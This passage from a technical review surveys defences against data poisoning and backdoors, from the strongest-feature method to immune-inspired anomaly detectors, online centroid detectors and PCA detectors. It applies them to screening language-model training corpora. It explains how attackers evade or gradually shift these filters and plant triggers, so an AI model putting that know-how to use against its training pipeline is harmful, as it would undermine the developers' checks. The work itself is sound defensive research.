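where *n* is the size of the dataset, ε measures the error of the formulas in step 1 and *C* is a constant. Then the strongest group of size *p* is exactly the set of poisoned images. A defender would find this hard to use, because the proof doesn't give a value for *C*. It also applies to a perfect search by someone who knows *p*. A perfect search is impractical, so Khaddaj et al. try ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120, with 1,000 random starts for each.

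They tested the approximate version on eight poisoned copies of CIFAR-10, training another 100,000 models for each test. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's class after each defence. The last four attacks use images with correct labels. In two of these, the attacker also distorts the images so that the network relies more on the trigger.

| Attack | Data poisoned | No defence | Spectral signatures | Jin and colleagues | Strongest feature |
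|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 88% | 74% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Wrong labels | 5% | 96% | 95% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 50% | 10% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Wrong labels | 5% | 99% | 96% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Correct labels, distorted | 1.5% | 16% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Correct labels, distorted | 5% | 59% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Correct labels, undistorted | 5% | 26% | 9% | 10% | 4% |
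| Correct labels, undistorted | 10% | 51% | 25% | 26% | 3% |

The strongest-feature method was the only one that worked in every row. Jin and colleagues' defence, which assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better in the first six. It also reduced clean accuracy less, by under one percentage point compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the strongest-feature method. It did worse on undistorted images with correct labels, probably because these images help the model learn the class, which violates the defence's assumption.

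The loss of clean accuracy is not surprising, since the method deletes 10% of the data, or 20% in the second test. When 1.5% of the data is poisoned, at least 85% of the deleted images are clean.

### When the trigger is not the strongest feature

The assumption failed in the second of the eight tests, which had about 2,500 poisoned images. A random half of the data contained roughly 1,250 of them, enough for the network to learn the trigger so well that one more example made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Scores based on it gave a poisoned image only a 61% chance of ranking above a clean one, even though the researchers used the true list of poisoned images to calculate them.

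Khaddaj et al. fixed this by training on random subsets of 30% instead of 50%, which raised the figure to 99%. But they found the problem by checking how the networks responded to images already known to be poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one to trust. The argument that a trigger must be strong guarantees a steep rise somewhere between zero and *p* examples, but that rise may be far from where the defender measures.

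The assumption also fails when a natural feature is stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj et al. reply that the natural feature would then make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to target the planted one instead. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop anyone from manipulating the model, but it is less helpful for cleaning a dataset, because the algorithm might delete correct photographs of tennis balls and keep the planted images. If the dataset has no poison, the strongest feature must be a natural one, and the algorithm would still delete its quota of examples.

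The method also takes too much compute to use on a large language model, because it would mean training the model 100,000 times. Each small network took about 40 seconds to train, and 100,000 of them took about a day on 16 GPUs.

### How published defences hold up

If every defence depends on an assumption, a fair test should include attacks that break it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. About 73% tested their defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% used ImageNet. Most also didn't discuss how the defence affects a model with no backdoor. Pichler and colleagues had similarly complained about missing false positive rates.

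Abad and colleagues then ran over 3,000 experiments of their own, with five attacks and three image datasets. On CIFAR-100, triggers still worked 41% of the time after the spectral signatures defence was applied when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, and 95% of the time when 20% was. A simple patch trigger worked 94% of the time on the same dataset against a later version of Jin and colleagues' defence. The earlier version had stopped almost every such attack in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10.

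On ImageNet, most defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. The exception was Metasift, which screens the data before training. It cut the triggers' success rate to 1% or less and kept accuracy between about 66% and 80%. But this result didn't carry over to CIFAR-100, where Metasift left models with an accuracy of only 9% to 13%.

The comparison is probably too harsh on some of these methods, because Abad and colleagues used each one's default settings. They acknowledge that tuning might have improved the results, but a defender who doesn't know the attack would have trouble tuning the methods. The experiments covered only images, so they don't show how well similar defences would work on text.

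### When most of the data is bad

Most of these methods also assume that more than half the examples are clean. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied learning without that assumption in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. In their setting, a share α of the data comes from the distribution of interest, and the rest can be anything, including examples chosen by an attacker.

If α is one half, the attacker can add a copy of the real data, shifted to a different place. The learner then has two clouds of points that differ only in location and cannot tell which is real. If α is 10%, the attacker could add nine false clouds.

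The learner can still produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues call this *list-decodable learning*. They showed that in many problems, the list's length need only depend on 1/α, not on the size of the dataset. Bad data that resembles the clean data can't move the answer far, and bad data that looks very different forms its own group, which adds another candidate. When the task is to estimate an average, the error of the best candidate is at most roughly σ/√α, where σ is a bound on the spread of the clean data. So this approach also assumes that the clean data isn't spread too widely.

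Choosing from the list takes a little outside information. Charikar and colleagues also studied *semi-verified learning*, in which somebody has checked a few examples by hand. The number of checked examples needed to choose among *m* candidates grows only with the logarithm of *m*, so squaring the length of the list only doubles the number needed. But the learner can choose only from what is on the list, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced lists of low accuracy, which made the final answer inaccurate too.

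An attacker is unlikely to supply most of a web-sized dataset, but could easily write most of what it contains about an obscure company or a minor historical event. Most documents on that subject would then be corrupted, even if 99.9% of the whole dataset is clean. A detector that assumes the majority is clean would accept the attacker's version. A few checked documents on the subject could correct it, but the defender would first have to know which subject to check.

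The strongest-feature method looks for the group of examples that most improve the model's results on one another, and treats every example outside that group as normal. It measures this on the suspect data, without a reference set, but relies on Khaddaj et al.'s assumption that the strongest such group is the planted one. It fails when a natural feature is stronger, or when the poison is so plentiful that one more poisoned example makes no difference. The first computer immune systems instead started from a set of trusted examples, which their designers called "self".

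## Negative selection: computer immune systems with a fixed self

In immunology, *self* is the body's own cells and molecules, and *non-self* is everything else, such as bacteria and viruses. An *artificial immune system* is a program that copies part of how the immune system works. The researchers who first built these systems for computer security defined self as normal data, such as the contents of a program file or the usual connections on a network.

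The body has to recognise viruses it has never encountered. It does this partly with T cells, white blood cells whose receptors have partly random shapes. With enough random shapes, some T cells will bind to almost any invader, but others will bind to the body's own proteins. *Artificial Immune Systems* (Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin, 2010) describes how the body removes these. Young T cells move to the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, where they are exposed to a wide sample of the body's proteins. Any T cell that reacts to one of them dies. Immunologists call this *negative selection*. The surviving T cells carry no information about any particular virus, but because they did not react to the body's own proteins in the thymus, whatever they react to later is probably foreign.

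### From T cells to random strings

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, used the same idea to detect changes to files, such as those a computer virus makes. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, credits them with the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the normal data into strings of equal length. These strings are self.
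2. Generate random strings of the same length as candidate detectors.
3. Delete every candidate that matches a self string.
4. Compare the surviving detectors with the data from then on, and report a change if any of them matches.

Forrest and colleagues used *r-contiguous matching*, in which two strings match if they agree in at least *r* consecutive positions. They chose this looser rule because exact matching would require a separate detector for every possible non-self string.

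In one of their examples, the file is 1011011100110000 and *r* is 2. Splitting it gives the self strings 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The candidate 1100 ends in the same two bits as 0000, so the algorithm deletes it. The candidate 1101 doesn't match any self string in two neighbouring positions, so the algorithm keeps it as a detector. If a virus later changes 0000 to 0100, 1101 matches the new string in the middle two positions, and the algorithm reports a change.

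Of the 16 possible strings, only 1101 is a valid detector, and it matches eight of the 12 non-self strings. The other four are *holes*, non-self strings that no valid detector can match, because any detector that matched them would also match self. One hole is 1000, which shares its first two bits with the self string 1011 and its last three with the self string 0000. Forrest and colleagues warned that a virus made of pieces of the original program could escape detection in a similar way. They thought such a virus would be very hard to write, and suggested making it even harder by splitting the file into strings of a different length on each computer.

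Each computer also generates its own random detectors, so one computer may catch a change that another misses. If each misses 10% of changes independently, five computers together miss only 0.001%.

### The cost of random detectors

Let *P* be the probability that two random strings match. One detector misses a random change with probability 1 − P, so *N* detectors all miss it with probability (1 − P)^N, which is roughly e^(−PN). Setting this equal to a miss rate *f* gives

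N = −ln f / P

This number doesn't depend on how much data there is to protect. For 32-bit strings with *r* = 8, *P* is 0.0502, and 46 detectors should catch about 90% of random changes to a file of any size.

The expensive part is finding those 46 detectors. A random candidate survives only if it avoids every one of the N_S self strings, which has probability (1 − P)^(N_S). The number of candidates that the algorithm must generate is therefore

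−ln f / (P(1 − P)^(N_S))

This grows exponentially with the number of self strings. With the same settings and a miss rate of 10%, it gives:

| Self strings | Random candidates needed |
|---|---|
| 8 | about 70 |
| 100 | about 7,900 |
| 128 | about 34,000 |
| 200 | about 1.4 million |
| 1,000 | about 10²⁴ |

Two hundred 32-bit strings are only 800 bytes of data. When Forrest and colleagues tested the algorithm on 128 random strings, it needed 34,915 candidates on average, close to the number predicted. The detectors caught 84% of changes, below the predicted 91%.

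A larger *r* makes matches rarer, so more candidates survive. The algorithm needs the fewest candidates when *P* is about 1/N_S, and that number is only about six times the number of self strings. But with a larger *r*, each detector matches fewer strings, so the algorithm needs more detectors, and it still has to compare the candidates with the self strings.

Real files were also easier to protect than random ones. With *r* = 9, Forrest and colleagues protected a program file of 655 strings using ten detectors, which took about 7,300 candidates to find. The detectors caught a virus in all 100 trials. Real programs are less random than the formula assumes, and the virus changed many strings at once.

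### LISYS

Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, used negative selection to look for intruders on a network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. Their system, LISYS, represents each connection as a 49-bit string that identifies the two computers and the service they are using, such as email. Self is the set of connections that occur often. Each computer has 100 detectors, and *r* is 12.

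A new detector spends four days monitoring the network, and LISYS deletes it if it matches any connection in that time. If it survives, it can raise an alert after about ten matches close together. The alert goes to a human operator, who has a day to confirm that something is wrong. A confirmed detector can become a *memory detector*, which lives much longer and raises an alert after a single match. If the operator doesn't respond, LISYS treats the alert as a false alarm and deletes the detector. This step reduced false alarms by a factor of three. LISYS also replaces ordinary detectors after about two weeks on average, so its definition of self isn't completely fixed.

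Each computer scrambles the strings in its own way before matching them, so each has different holes. This improved detection of non-self strings that resembled self by up to a factor of three.

In simulations, LISYS detected all seven recorded intrusions that Hofmeyr and Forrest tested and averaged 1.76 false alarms a day, or about one for every 14,000 connections. These are very good results, but two choices made the task easier. Hofmeyr and Forrest removed about a third of the recorded connections, including those to web servers, because these servers constantly communicate with new computers and have no stable pattern of normal traffic. They also simulated normal traffic by drawing at random from the recorded connections, so normal behaviour never changed during the test.

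*A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System* (Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest, 2003) reports a more realistic test, using 62 days of traffic in its original order. It compares LISYS with a plain list of the 860 distinct packets (small units of network data) that appeared in the first 30 days. Any packet not on the list counted as an attack.

| Method | Attack packets flagged | False alarms per day |
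|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 97.7% | 101.7 |
| LISYS | 61.4% | 4.1 |

LISYS raised far fewer false alarms because it accepts packets that resemble but don't exactly match normal ones, and it requires several matches before raising an alert. It also missed more attacks, including a 12-packet attack that it missed in 119 of 120 runs, probably because this version needed about 100 matches to raise an alert.

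LISYS also needs an assumption that limits how far it generalises from the normal packets it has seen, because, as Glickman and colleagues point out, any number of normal packets is consistent with every possible packet being normal. The limit comes mainly from the choice of *r*.

### Kim and Bentley on network traffic

LISYS records very little about each connection, so it can't detect an attack inside a connection that looks ordinary. In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, Kim and Bentley described connections more fully, using 33 fields that included a connection's length and number of packets. They split the traffic into 13 types and tested negative selection on one of them, using 154 normal connections as self.

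The formula predicted that with *r* = 4, fewer than 1,000 candidates would yield enough detectors to catch 80% of intrusions, but the program ran for a day without finding a valid detector. When Kim and Bentley raised *r* to 9, the program took about 20 hours to find 1,000 detectors, which caught less than 16% of the connections in each of four simulated attacks.

Kim and Bentley calculated that catching 80% would take about 644 million detectors and 1,429 years on the same computer. These figures seem about ten times too high, because the 1994 formula gives roughly 71 million detectors and 160 years with their settings. Either way, the method was impractical on their 400-megahertz computer, even for data covering less than 20 minutes of traffic.

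The 1,000 detectors also flagged 12.6% of normal connections they had not seen before, almost as large as the share of attacks they flagged. Detection and false alarms rose together as the number of detectors increased from 100 to 1,000. The fields and the matching rule did not separate attacks from normal traffic, so using a faster computer to generate more detectors would probably have increased both. Kim and Bentley concluded that negative selection should only filter out bad detectors, and that another process should create good ones.

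### Spheres in high dimensions

Later versions of negative selection represent each example as a list of measurements instead of a string of bits. Each example is then a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, and each detector is a sphere that flags any point inside it. The algorithm tries to fill the space around the normal points with spheres.

*A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, 2005) found that this version detected far fewer attacks than standard statistical methods on a well-known set of network data. With 41 measurements per connection, it detected only 1% to 2% of the attacks. It raised no false alarms, but this means little, because the normal examples in the test included those it had trained on.

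*On the Use of Hyperspheres in Artificial Immune Systems*, by the same researchers, explains the failure through the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. A circle that touches all four sides of a square covers 79% of it. The equivalent sphere covers about 0.25% of a ten-dimensional cube and less than one part in 10²¹ of a 41-dimensional one. Spheres of that size can't fill the space, and larger ones stick out of the cube and still miss many of its corners. The algorithm checked its coverage with only about five random points, too few to reveal how poor the coverage was, and stopped after making 1.4 detectors on average.

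Stibor and Timmis, in *Comments on Real-Valued Negative Selection*, question whether the detectors are necessary. A program could instead draw a small sphere around each normal example and flag anything outside every sphere. This method needs no random search, and it had matched or outperformed negative selection in earlier tests.

Another alternative is the *one-class support vector machine*, which learns a boundary around most of the normal examples and leaves a chosen share of them outside. Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, found that it needed only normal examples, whereas negative selection with spheres needed both normal and abnormal ones to be accurate. Needing abnormal examples removes much of negative selection's appeal, since its purpose is to detect attacks nobody has seen. *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection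 defined over Hamming Shape-Space* also rejects the string version for network intrusion detection.

Glickman and colleagues give one good reason to prefer detectors for non-self. When many computers divide the detectors among themselves, any one of them can raise an alert as soon as one of its detectors matches. If they divided a list of normal examples instead, every computer would have to check that the new example matched nothing in its part of the list before any of them could raise an alert. This advantage is useful on a network, but much less so to someone who has all the data in one place.

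### Storing every detector at once

Elberfeld and Textor answered the objection about computing time by avoiding the random search. Their algorithms build a compressed representation of all valid detectors in *polynomial time*, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the input's size instead of exponentially. Textor's *Negative Selection Algorithms* describes versions for two kinds of detector.

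The simpler kind, an *r-chunk detector*, specifies *r* bits at one position and matches any string that has them there. In the four-string example, the self strings begin with 10, 01 or 00, so the only valid detector for the first two positions is 11. The only valid detector for the middle two is 10, and the valid detectors for the last two are 01 and 10. A program can find these four detectors by reading the self strings once and noting which pairs are missing at each position. Together they match 11 of the 12 non-self strings, all except 1000.

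The program then counts how many detectors match a new string and uses the count as an anomaly score. Counting is fast for r-chunk detectors. Textor warns that it may still be too slow for r-contiguous detectors on large files with large alphabets, but suggests a score that is easier to compute and often works about as well.

In 2012, Textor tested the efficient string versions on 14 datasets and found them competitive with other anomaly detectors. This is good evidence that the earlier verdicts on negative selection were too sweeping, at least for sequences. The result doesn't apply to the version with spheres, which has a different problem.

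The efficient algorithms reduce the computation needed to apply a definition of normal, but they don't improve the definition. Forrest and colleagues said that their method required uncorrupted data at the start and fairly stable data afterwards, and the efficient algorithms still have both requirements. Any string in the self set gets an anomaly score of zero, whether or not it belongs there. In the four-string example, adding one corrupted string, 1100, to self would eliminate the only valid r-contiguous detector, 1101, and leave the algorithm unable to flag anything.

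The definition of self also goes out of date. Kim, Bentley and colleagues (2008), in *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection*, attribute the many false alarms of anomaly detectors to their inability to keep up with changes in legitimate use. Updating self can help, but it also gives an attacker a chance to add bad examples to it. Immunologists have a deeper objection. The body tolerates foreign bacteria in the gut, so being foreign can't be enough to provoke an immune response.

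### A training corpus as self

None of these researchers screened training data for a language model, so we can only infer what their results mean for a training corpus. The self set would be a collection of vetted documents, which makes it a reference set. With r-chunk detectors, computing time would probably be less of an obstacle than vetting enough text to represent everything a model should learn from without letting in any poison. If a few of the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment got into the vetted collection, the filter would learn to accept their trigger.

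If the collection is clean, the filter should easily flag those 250 documents, because the collection would not contain their long runs of random tokens. But it would also flag unfamiliar languages and the name of any company newer than the collection. New, harmless things appear in web text all the time, as they did in the web server traffic that Hofmeyr and Forrest had to remove.

False claims would be harder to catch. The report about the Fort Worth Astros names a real city and a real team, and only the combination is wrong. A filter that compares short stretches of text would accept both names. If it compared longer stretches, it could flag the combination, but it would also flag most true sentences that nobody had written before. Using a model's representations instead of the text might capture more of the meaning, but a representation can have thousands of dimensions, and spheres already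 failed with 41 dimensions.

LISYS's confirmation step would also be difficult to copy. A small team could review the 18,000 or so false alarms that a corpus of 260 million documents would produce at a rate of one per 14,000, but the real number would almost certainly be much higher because web text is far more varied than the connections between 50 computers. LISYS also deletes a detector when nobody confirms its alert, so a team that fell behind would steadily weaken the filter.

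Negative selection treats an example as normal if no detector matches it. The matching rule determines how closely the example must resemble a collection of data that somebody has vouched for. An attacker can defeat the method by corrupting that collection before the detectors are generated, or by building the attack out of normal pieces. The method can also fail without an attacker, because normal data drifts away from the fixed collection over time.

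## Online anomaly detectors that keep updating what is normal

An *online* anomaly detector can keep up with changing data by continuously updating its standard for what is normal. It checks each new example against the current standard and, if the example passes, uses it to adjust that standard. Nobody vets these examples, so anyone who can send data to the detector can influence its standard. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much influence an attacker gets over one very simple detector of this kind.

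### A moving centre

Their detector treats each example as a point in space and computes the mean of the normal points, called the *centroid*. It accepts any new point within a fixed distance *r* of the centroid, then recalculates the mean with that point included. Several intrusion detection systems have used this method because it needs little computation.

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a point A that lies outside the boundary. The attacker first sends a point just inside the boundary, in the direction of A. The detector accepts it, which moves the centroid, and with it the boundary, slightly towards A. The next point can therefore be a little further out, and after enough steps A is inside the boundary. Kloft and Laskov proved that points at the edge move the centroid fastest. They assume that the attacker always knows where the centroid is, which is realistic if the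 attacker can watch the same traffic as the detector.

The number of points the attacker needs depends on the detector's memory. If the mean covers every point since the start, beginning with *n* clean ones, the *k*-th attack point is one of *n* + *k* and moves the centroid by r/(n + k). Adding up these shrinking steps, *i* attack points move it by at most

r · ln(1 + i/n)

The detector can instead give each new point a fixed weight of 1/n, so that old points gradually fade. This is roughly like averaging the latest *n* points. Every step is then r/n, and the total is

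r · i/n

With *n* = 1,000, the attacker needs about this many points:

| Shift needed | If the detector keeps everything | If old points fade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 |
| 1r | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3r | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5r | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the effort an attack requires grows exponentially when the detector keeps all past data. But this long memory slows the detector's response to honest change just as much. If normal traffic shifts to a new position, a detector that has averaged 20,000 points needs another 20,000 to move halfway there, even if it accepts them all. A detector with a fixed weight of 1/1,000 needs about 700. The formulas treat honest and hostile points the same way, so a detector that adapts quickly to honest change can also be misled quickly.

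Kloft and Laskov looked for a safer way to phase out old data points. Discarding a random old point gives the attacker the same progress on average as gradually reducing the weight of all of them, and discarding the oldest is no safer. They expected discarding the stored point nearest to the new one to be safer, since this keeps the collection varied. But in simulations with 100 stored points, the attacker's progress was still linear, and it was faster in higher dimensions. In high dimensions, this rule was less secure than gradually reducing the weight of all old points.

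### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν and the old points fade, the honest points pull the centroid back. When the centroid has moved a distance *D*, each new point pushes it forward by νr/n on average because of the attacker, and back by (1 − ν)D/n because of everyone else. These balance at

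D = r · ν/(1 − ν)

On average, the attacker can't push the centroid beyond this distance, however long the attack lasts. If the attacker controls 5% of the data, the limit is 0.053*r*. At 20% it is 0.25*r*, and at 50% it is *r*. This is a much better guarantee than logarithmic growth, which slows the attacker but sets no limit.

The guarantee assumes that the mean of the honest data never changes, in which case the detector would have little reason to update. When the honest mean moves slowly, the same pull should keep the centroid fairly close to it, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

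It also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. In practice, as the centroid moves away, some honest points fall outside the boundary and stop pulling the centroid back. If the honest points all lie within *r* of the original centre, the detector rejects them all once the centroid has moved more than 2*r*, and it can't recover by itself.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false positive rate rises above a limit α, the operator stops the updates and restores an earlier, safe version of the detector. The attacker's limit is then

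r · (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058r, only slightly more than before. But a sudden legitimate change also raises the false positive rate, so the safeguard can stop the detector from updating just when it needs to. Kloft and Laskov warn that too strict a limit would switch off the updates almost permanently.

### Tests on web requests

To test these results, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of requests to a research institute's web server and sampled 2,950 of them as normal data. They also collected 69 attacks based on 20 known exploits. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

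In the first test, the attacker supplied all the new data to a detector that stored 250 requests and discarded the one nearest to each new request. Replacing between 2% and 35% of the stored requests was enough to get the attacks accepted. The attacker progressed about half as fast as the formula for fading points predicts, partly because the attacker had to build real requests and could only approximate the ideal points.

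The 20 exploits were only 0.058r to 0.179r outside the boundary. At such distances, keeping every old point makes hardly any difference (first row of the table). The attacker's share of the traffic matters much more. According to the formula, the attacker would need 5.5% of the traffic for the nearest exploit and about 15% for the furthest.

These predictions were accurate. For one of the furthest exploits, with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. For the nearest, it failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%. Producing 5% of the traffic could take a very large number of requests on a busy site, but only a few an hour on a quiet one. Like the simulations of LISYS, these tests drew normal traffic at random from a fixed pool, so they don't show how the detector performs when drift and an attack happen together.

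Detectors that don't use centroids also have this problem. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many poisoned examples an attacker would need against other detectors, including the one-class support vector machine. It describes the poisoning as a form of concept drift, a change in what the data looks like over time.

### Raising the poison a little each week

Many systems update in batches instead of after every example. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector that operators typically retrain weekly. The detector monitors traffic volume on each link of a large network to find floods meant to knock a victim offline.

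Like spectral signatures, the detector looks for the directions of greatest variation, using *principal component analysis* (PCA). But it treats the top four directions as normal and flags traffic that departs too far from them. An attacker can therefore hide a future flood by adding traffic during training, which the researchers call *chaff*, to increase variation along the flood's route. With enough chaff, the detector learns that large swings on that route are normal.

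On data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs, the unpoisoned detector missed 4% of simulated floods. One week of chaff that raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. This attacker knew only the current traffic on the link where the chaff entered. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could raise the miss rate to 38% with the same 10% increase, but nobody is likely to have that information.

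A sudden increase in traffic may look suspicious, so in the *Boiling Frog* attack the attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more each week. The detector removes whatever it flags before retraining, but the chaff it misses shifts what it treats as normal, so it allows slightly more the next week. With the volume rising by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) compares weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The slower schedules took many weeks to achieve the same effect but were harder to notice.

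The multi-week tests used synthetic traffic with no long-term drift. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) explains that the real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the detector didn't work consistently from week to week, even without an attack. It also points out that a learner can't distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. An operator could keep an old copy of the standard to measure its total change, but this wouldn't show who caused it.

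### ANTIDOTE

ANTIDOTE is their more robust version of the detector. Ordinary PCA measures variation by the variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. ANTIDOTE instead uses the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it is 1. If an attacker changes the 5 to 500, it is still 1, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to about 222.

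ANTIDOTE searches for the directions in which this measure is largest and uses a median to locate the centre of the data. It sets its alarm threshold using a distribution that allows for more extreme values than the bell curve. Heavy poisoning swung the ordinary detector's main direction towards the attacker's route but moved ANTIDOTE's much less. Rubinstein and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE limited evasion far better than ordinary PCA on nearly all routes through the network, and performed about as well when there was no attack.

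So ANTIDOTE improves on the trade-off, at least for this kind of attack. But its protection depends on the poison being a minority of the data, because a median resists extreme values only while they make up less than half of it. ANTIDOTE is also likely to be slow to accept a genuine change, because new behaviour that appears on two days of the week is still a minority of that week's measurements.

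An attacker may also want a detector to reject good data. Huang, Joseph and colleagues describe attacks on SpamBayes, an email filter that learns which words indicate spam. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, and after the filter trains on it, legitimate emails with those words start to look like spam. A business could use this to block a competitor's emails, and a similar attack on a filter for training data might remove accurate pages about a rival company.

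### Continual training and model-written data

A developer who keeps training a language model on new web text has a similar choice between a fixed filter, which goes out of date, and a filter that relearns from the text it accepts, which an attacker's text can gradually shift.

If a filter uses the average of the whole corpus, the bound means that the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest training set could move that average by only about a millionth of *r*. But poisoned documents that already fall inside the boundary would pass the filter without moving the average. The bound also limits only the shift in the filter's average, not the harm to the model, which depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share.

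If a filter kept a separate standard for each subject, its standards would be easier to shift. By the same formula, an attacker who wrote 75% of the new text about an obscure company could shift the standard for that company by 3r.

Training on text from earlier models creates a different problem. Kloft and Laskov's bound depends on independent data that keeps pulling the centroid back to its starting point. Text from a model that has learned the poison may not do this. They didn't study this case, but their equation is easy to extend. Suppose that a share *m* of the data from everyone except the attacker is model output, centred on the current centroid instead of the original one. Only the remaining data pulls the centroid back, so the limit becomes

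r · ν / ((1 − ν)(1 − m))

With an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, this gives:

| Model output as a share of the other data | Limit on the shift |
|---|---|
| None | 0.053r |
| 50% | 0.11r |
| 90% | 0.53r |
| 100% | No limit |

These figures are only an illustration, because a language model is much more complicated than a mean and its output won't be centred exactly on its training data. They still suggest that a developer should keep a supply of text that doesn't come from earlier models, and should not count model-written text as independent evidence of what is normal. A perplexity filter may also miss the problem, since model-written text tends to have low perplexity.

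An online centroid detector treats an example as normal if it is close enough to the average of the examples it has already accepted. That average starts from data believed to be clean, but incoming data makes up a growing share of it. An attacker who controls a large enough share of the incoming data can defeat the detector by submitting examples that stay inside the boundary and gradually move it. Some immunologists have proposed using evidence of damage as the standard instead of resemblance to past data.

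## Danger theory and the dendritic cell algorithm

In 1994, the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed that the immune system responds to damage, whether or not the cause is foreign. Under this *danger theory*, a virus that bursts cells provokes a response but a harmless bacterium does not, although both are foreign. The equivalent for training data would be to judge examples by how training on them affects the model, instead of by how closely they resemble other data.

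### Why foreignness is not enough

*The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems* (Aickelin and Cayzer, 2002) lists several observations behind the theory. The body tolerates food and gut bacteria. It sometimes attacks its own cells, which can be useful when those cells are under stress. The body also changes over a lifetime, so immune cells that learned early in life what to tolerate ought to attack whatever appears later. Yet a pregnant woman's immune system, for example, usually tolerates the foetus, even though some foetal proteins are non-self.

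Matzinger's explanation depends on how cells die. In a planned death, which happens constantly in healthy tissue, a cell breaks up but its contents stay wrapped in a membrane. An injured cell bursts and spills its contents, some of which act as *danger signals*. Nearby *dendritic cells*, a kind of white blood cell, detect these signals while collecting fragments of whatever is around them. They then travel to a lymph node and present the fragments, called *antigens*, to T cells.

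A T cell's response follows a two-signal rule, which Matzinger adapted from earlier immunologists. Signal one is a match between the T cell's receptor and an antigen. Signal two is confirmation from the dendritic cell that the antigen came from a site of danger. A T cell that receives both signals becomes active. It dies if it receives only signal one, and does not respond if it receives only signal two.

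The immune system can therefore attack harmless antigens near an injury for a while. But these antigens are still there after the injury heals, so the T cells that match them keep receiving signal one but no longer signal two, and die. This corrects the mistake, provided that the harmless antigen keeps appearing in safe conditions.

### From tissue to computers

Aickelin and Cayzer brought the theory into computing as a way to avoid the full description of self that negative selection needs. With danger signals, a program could ignore most unfamiliar activity and look closely only at activity near the damage. They suggested signals such as unusual memory use, unexpected file changes and program crashes. Non-self could also be a signal, but it would no longer be enough by itself to cause a response.

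In the body, "near" means physically close, which is a rough guide to what caused an injury. On a computer, it might be better to count programs as near each other if they started at about the same time or used the same files. Aickelin and Cayzer accepted that choosing good signals and a good measure of nearness would be difficult. They said they only wanted to know whether the theory could help them build better systems, and were not defending it as biology.

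### The dendritic cell algorithm

The best-known result is the *dendritic cell algorithm*, which dates from 2005. *Introducing Dendritic Cells as a Novel Immune-Inspired Algorithm for Anomaly Detection* (Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer, 2010) describes the two streams of data it takes in. One consists of signals, which measure how the whole system is doing. The other consists of labels for the items under suspicion, such as the name of each program as it acts. The algorithm only records when each item appeared and never examines the item itself.

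An expert sorts the signals into four categories in advance. *PAMPs*, named after molecular patterns that microbes carry, are known signs of an attack. Danger signals may indicate an attack, safe signals indicate normal operation, and inflammation amplifies the other three. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Each of many simulated cells collects labels and keeps running totals of the signals.
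2. When the total amount of signal reaches a cell's limit, the cell stops collecting.
3. The cell's verdict is "dangerous" or "normal", depending on which kind of signal dominated while it was collecting.
4. Every label in the cell receives that verdict, and a new cell takes its place.
5. An item's final score is the share of its verdicts that were "dangerous", from 0 to 1.

The cells have different limits, so they cover time windows of different lengths. An item that appears by chance just before an attack may fall in the same long window as the attack but not the same short one.

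The original version picked cells at random for each item, and Greensmith and Aickelin (2010), in *The Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, replaced it with a more predictable version because all the randomness made it hard to analyse. Widhalm, Goeschka and Kastner (2023), in *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, give the two sums that this version uses. If *D* is the danger signal and *S* is the safe signal, each time step adds

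S + D to the total that determines when the cell stops, and

D − 2S to the total that determines its verdict.

A positive second total means "dangerous". Safe signals count double, so the danger signals must add up to more than twice the safe ones.

### A worked example

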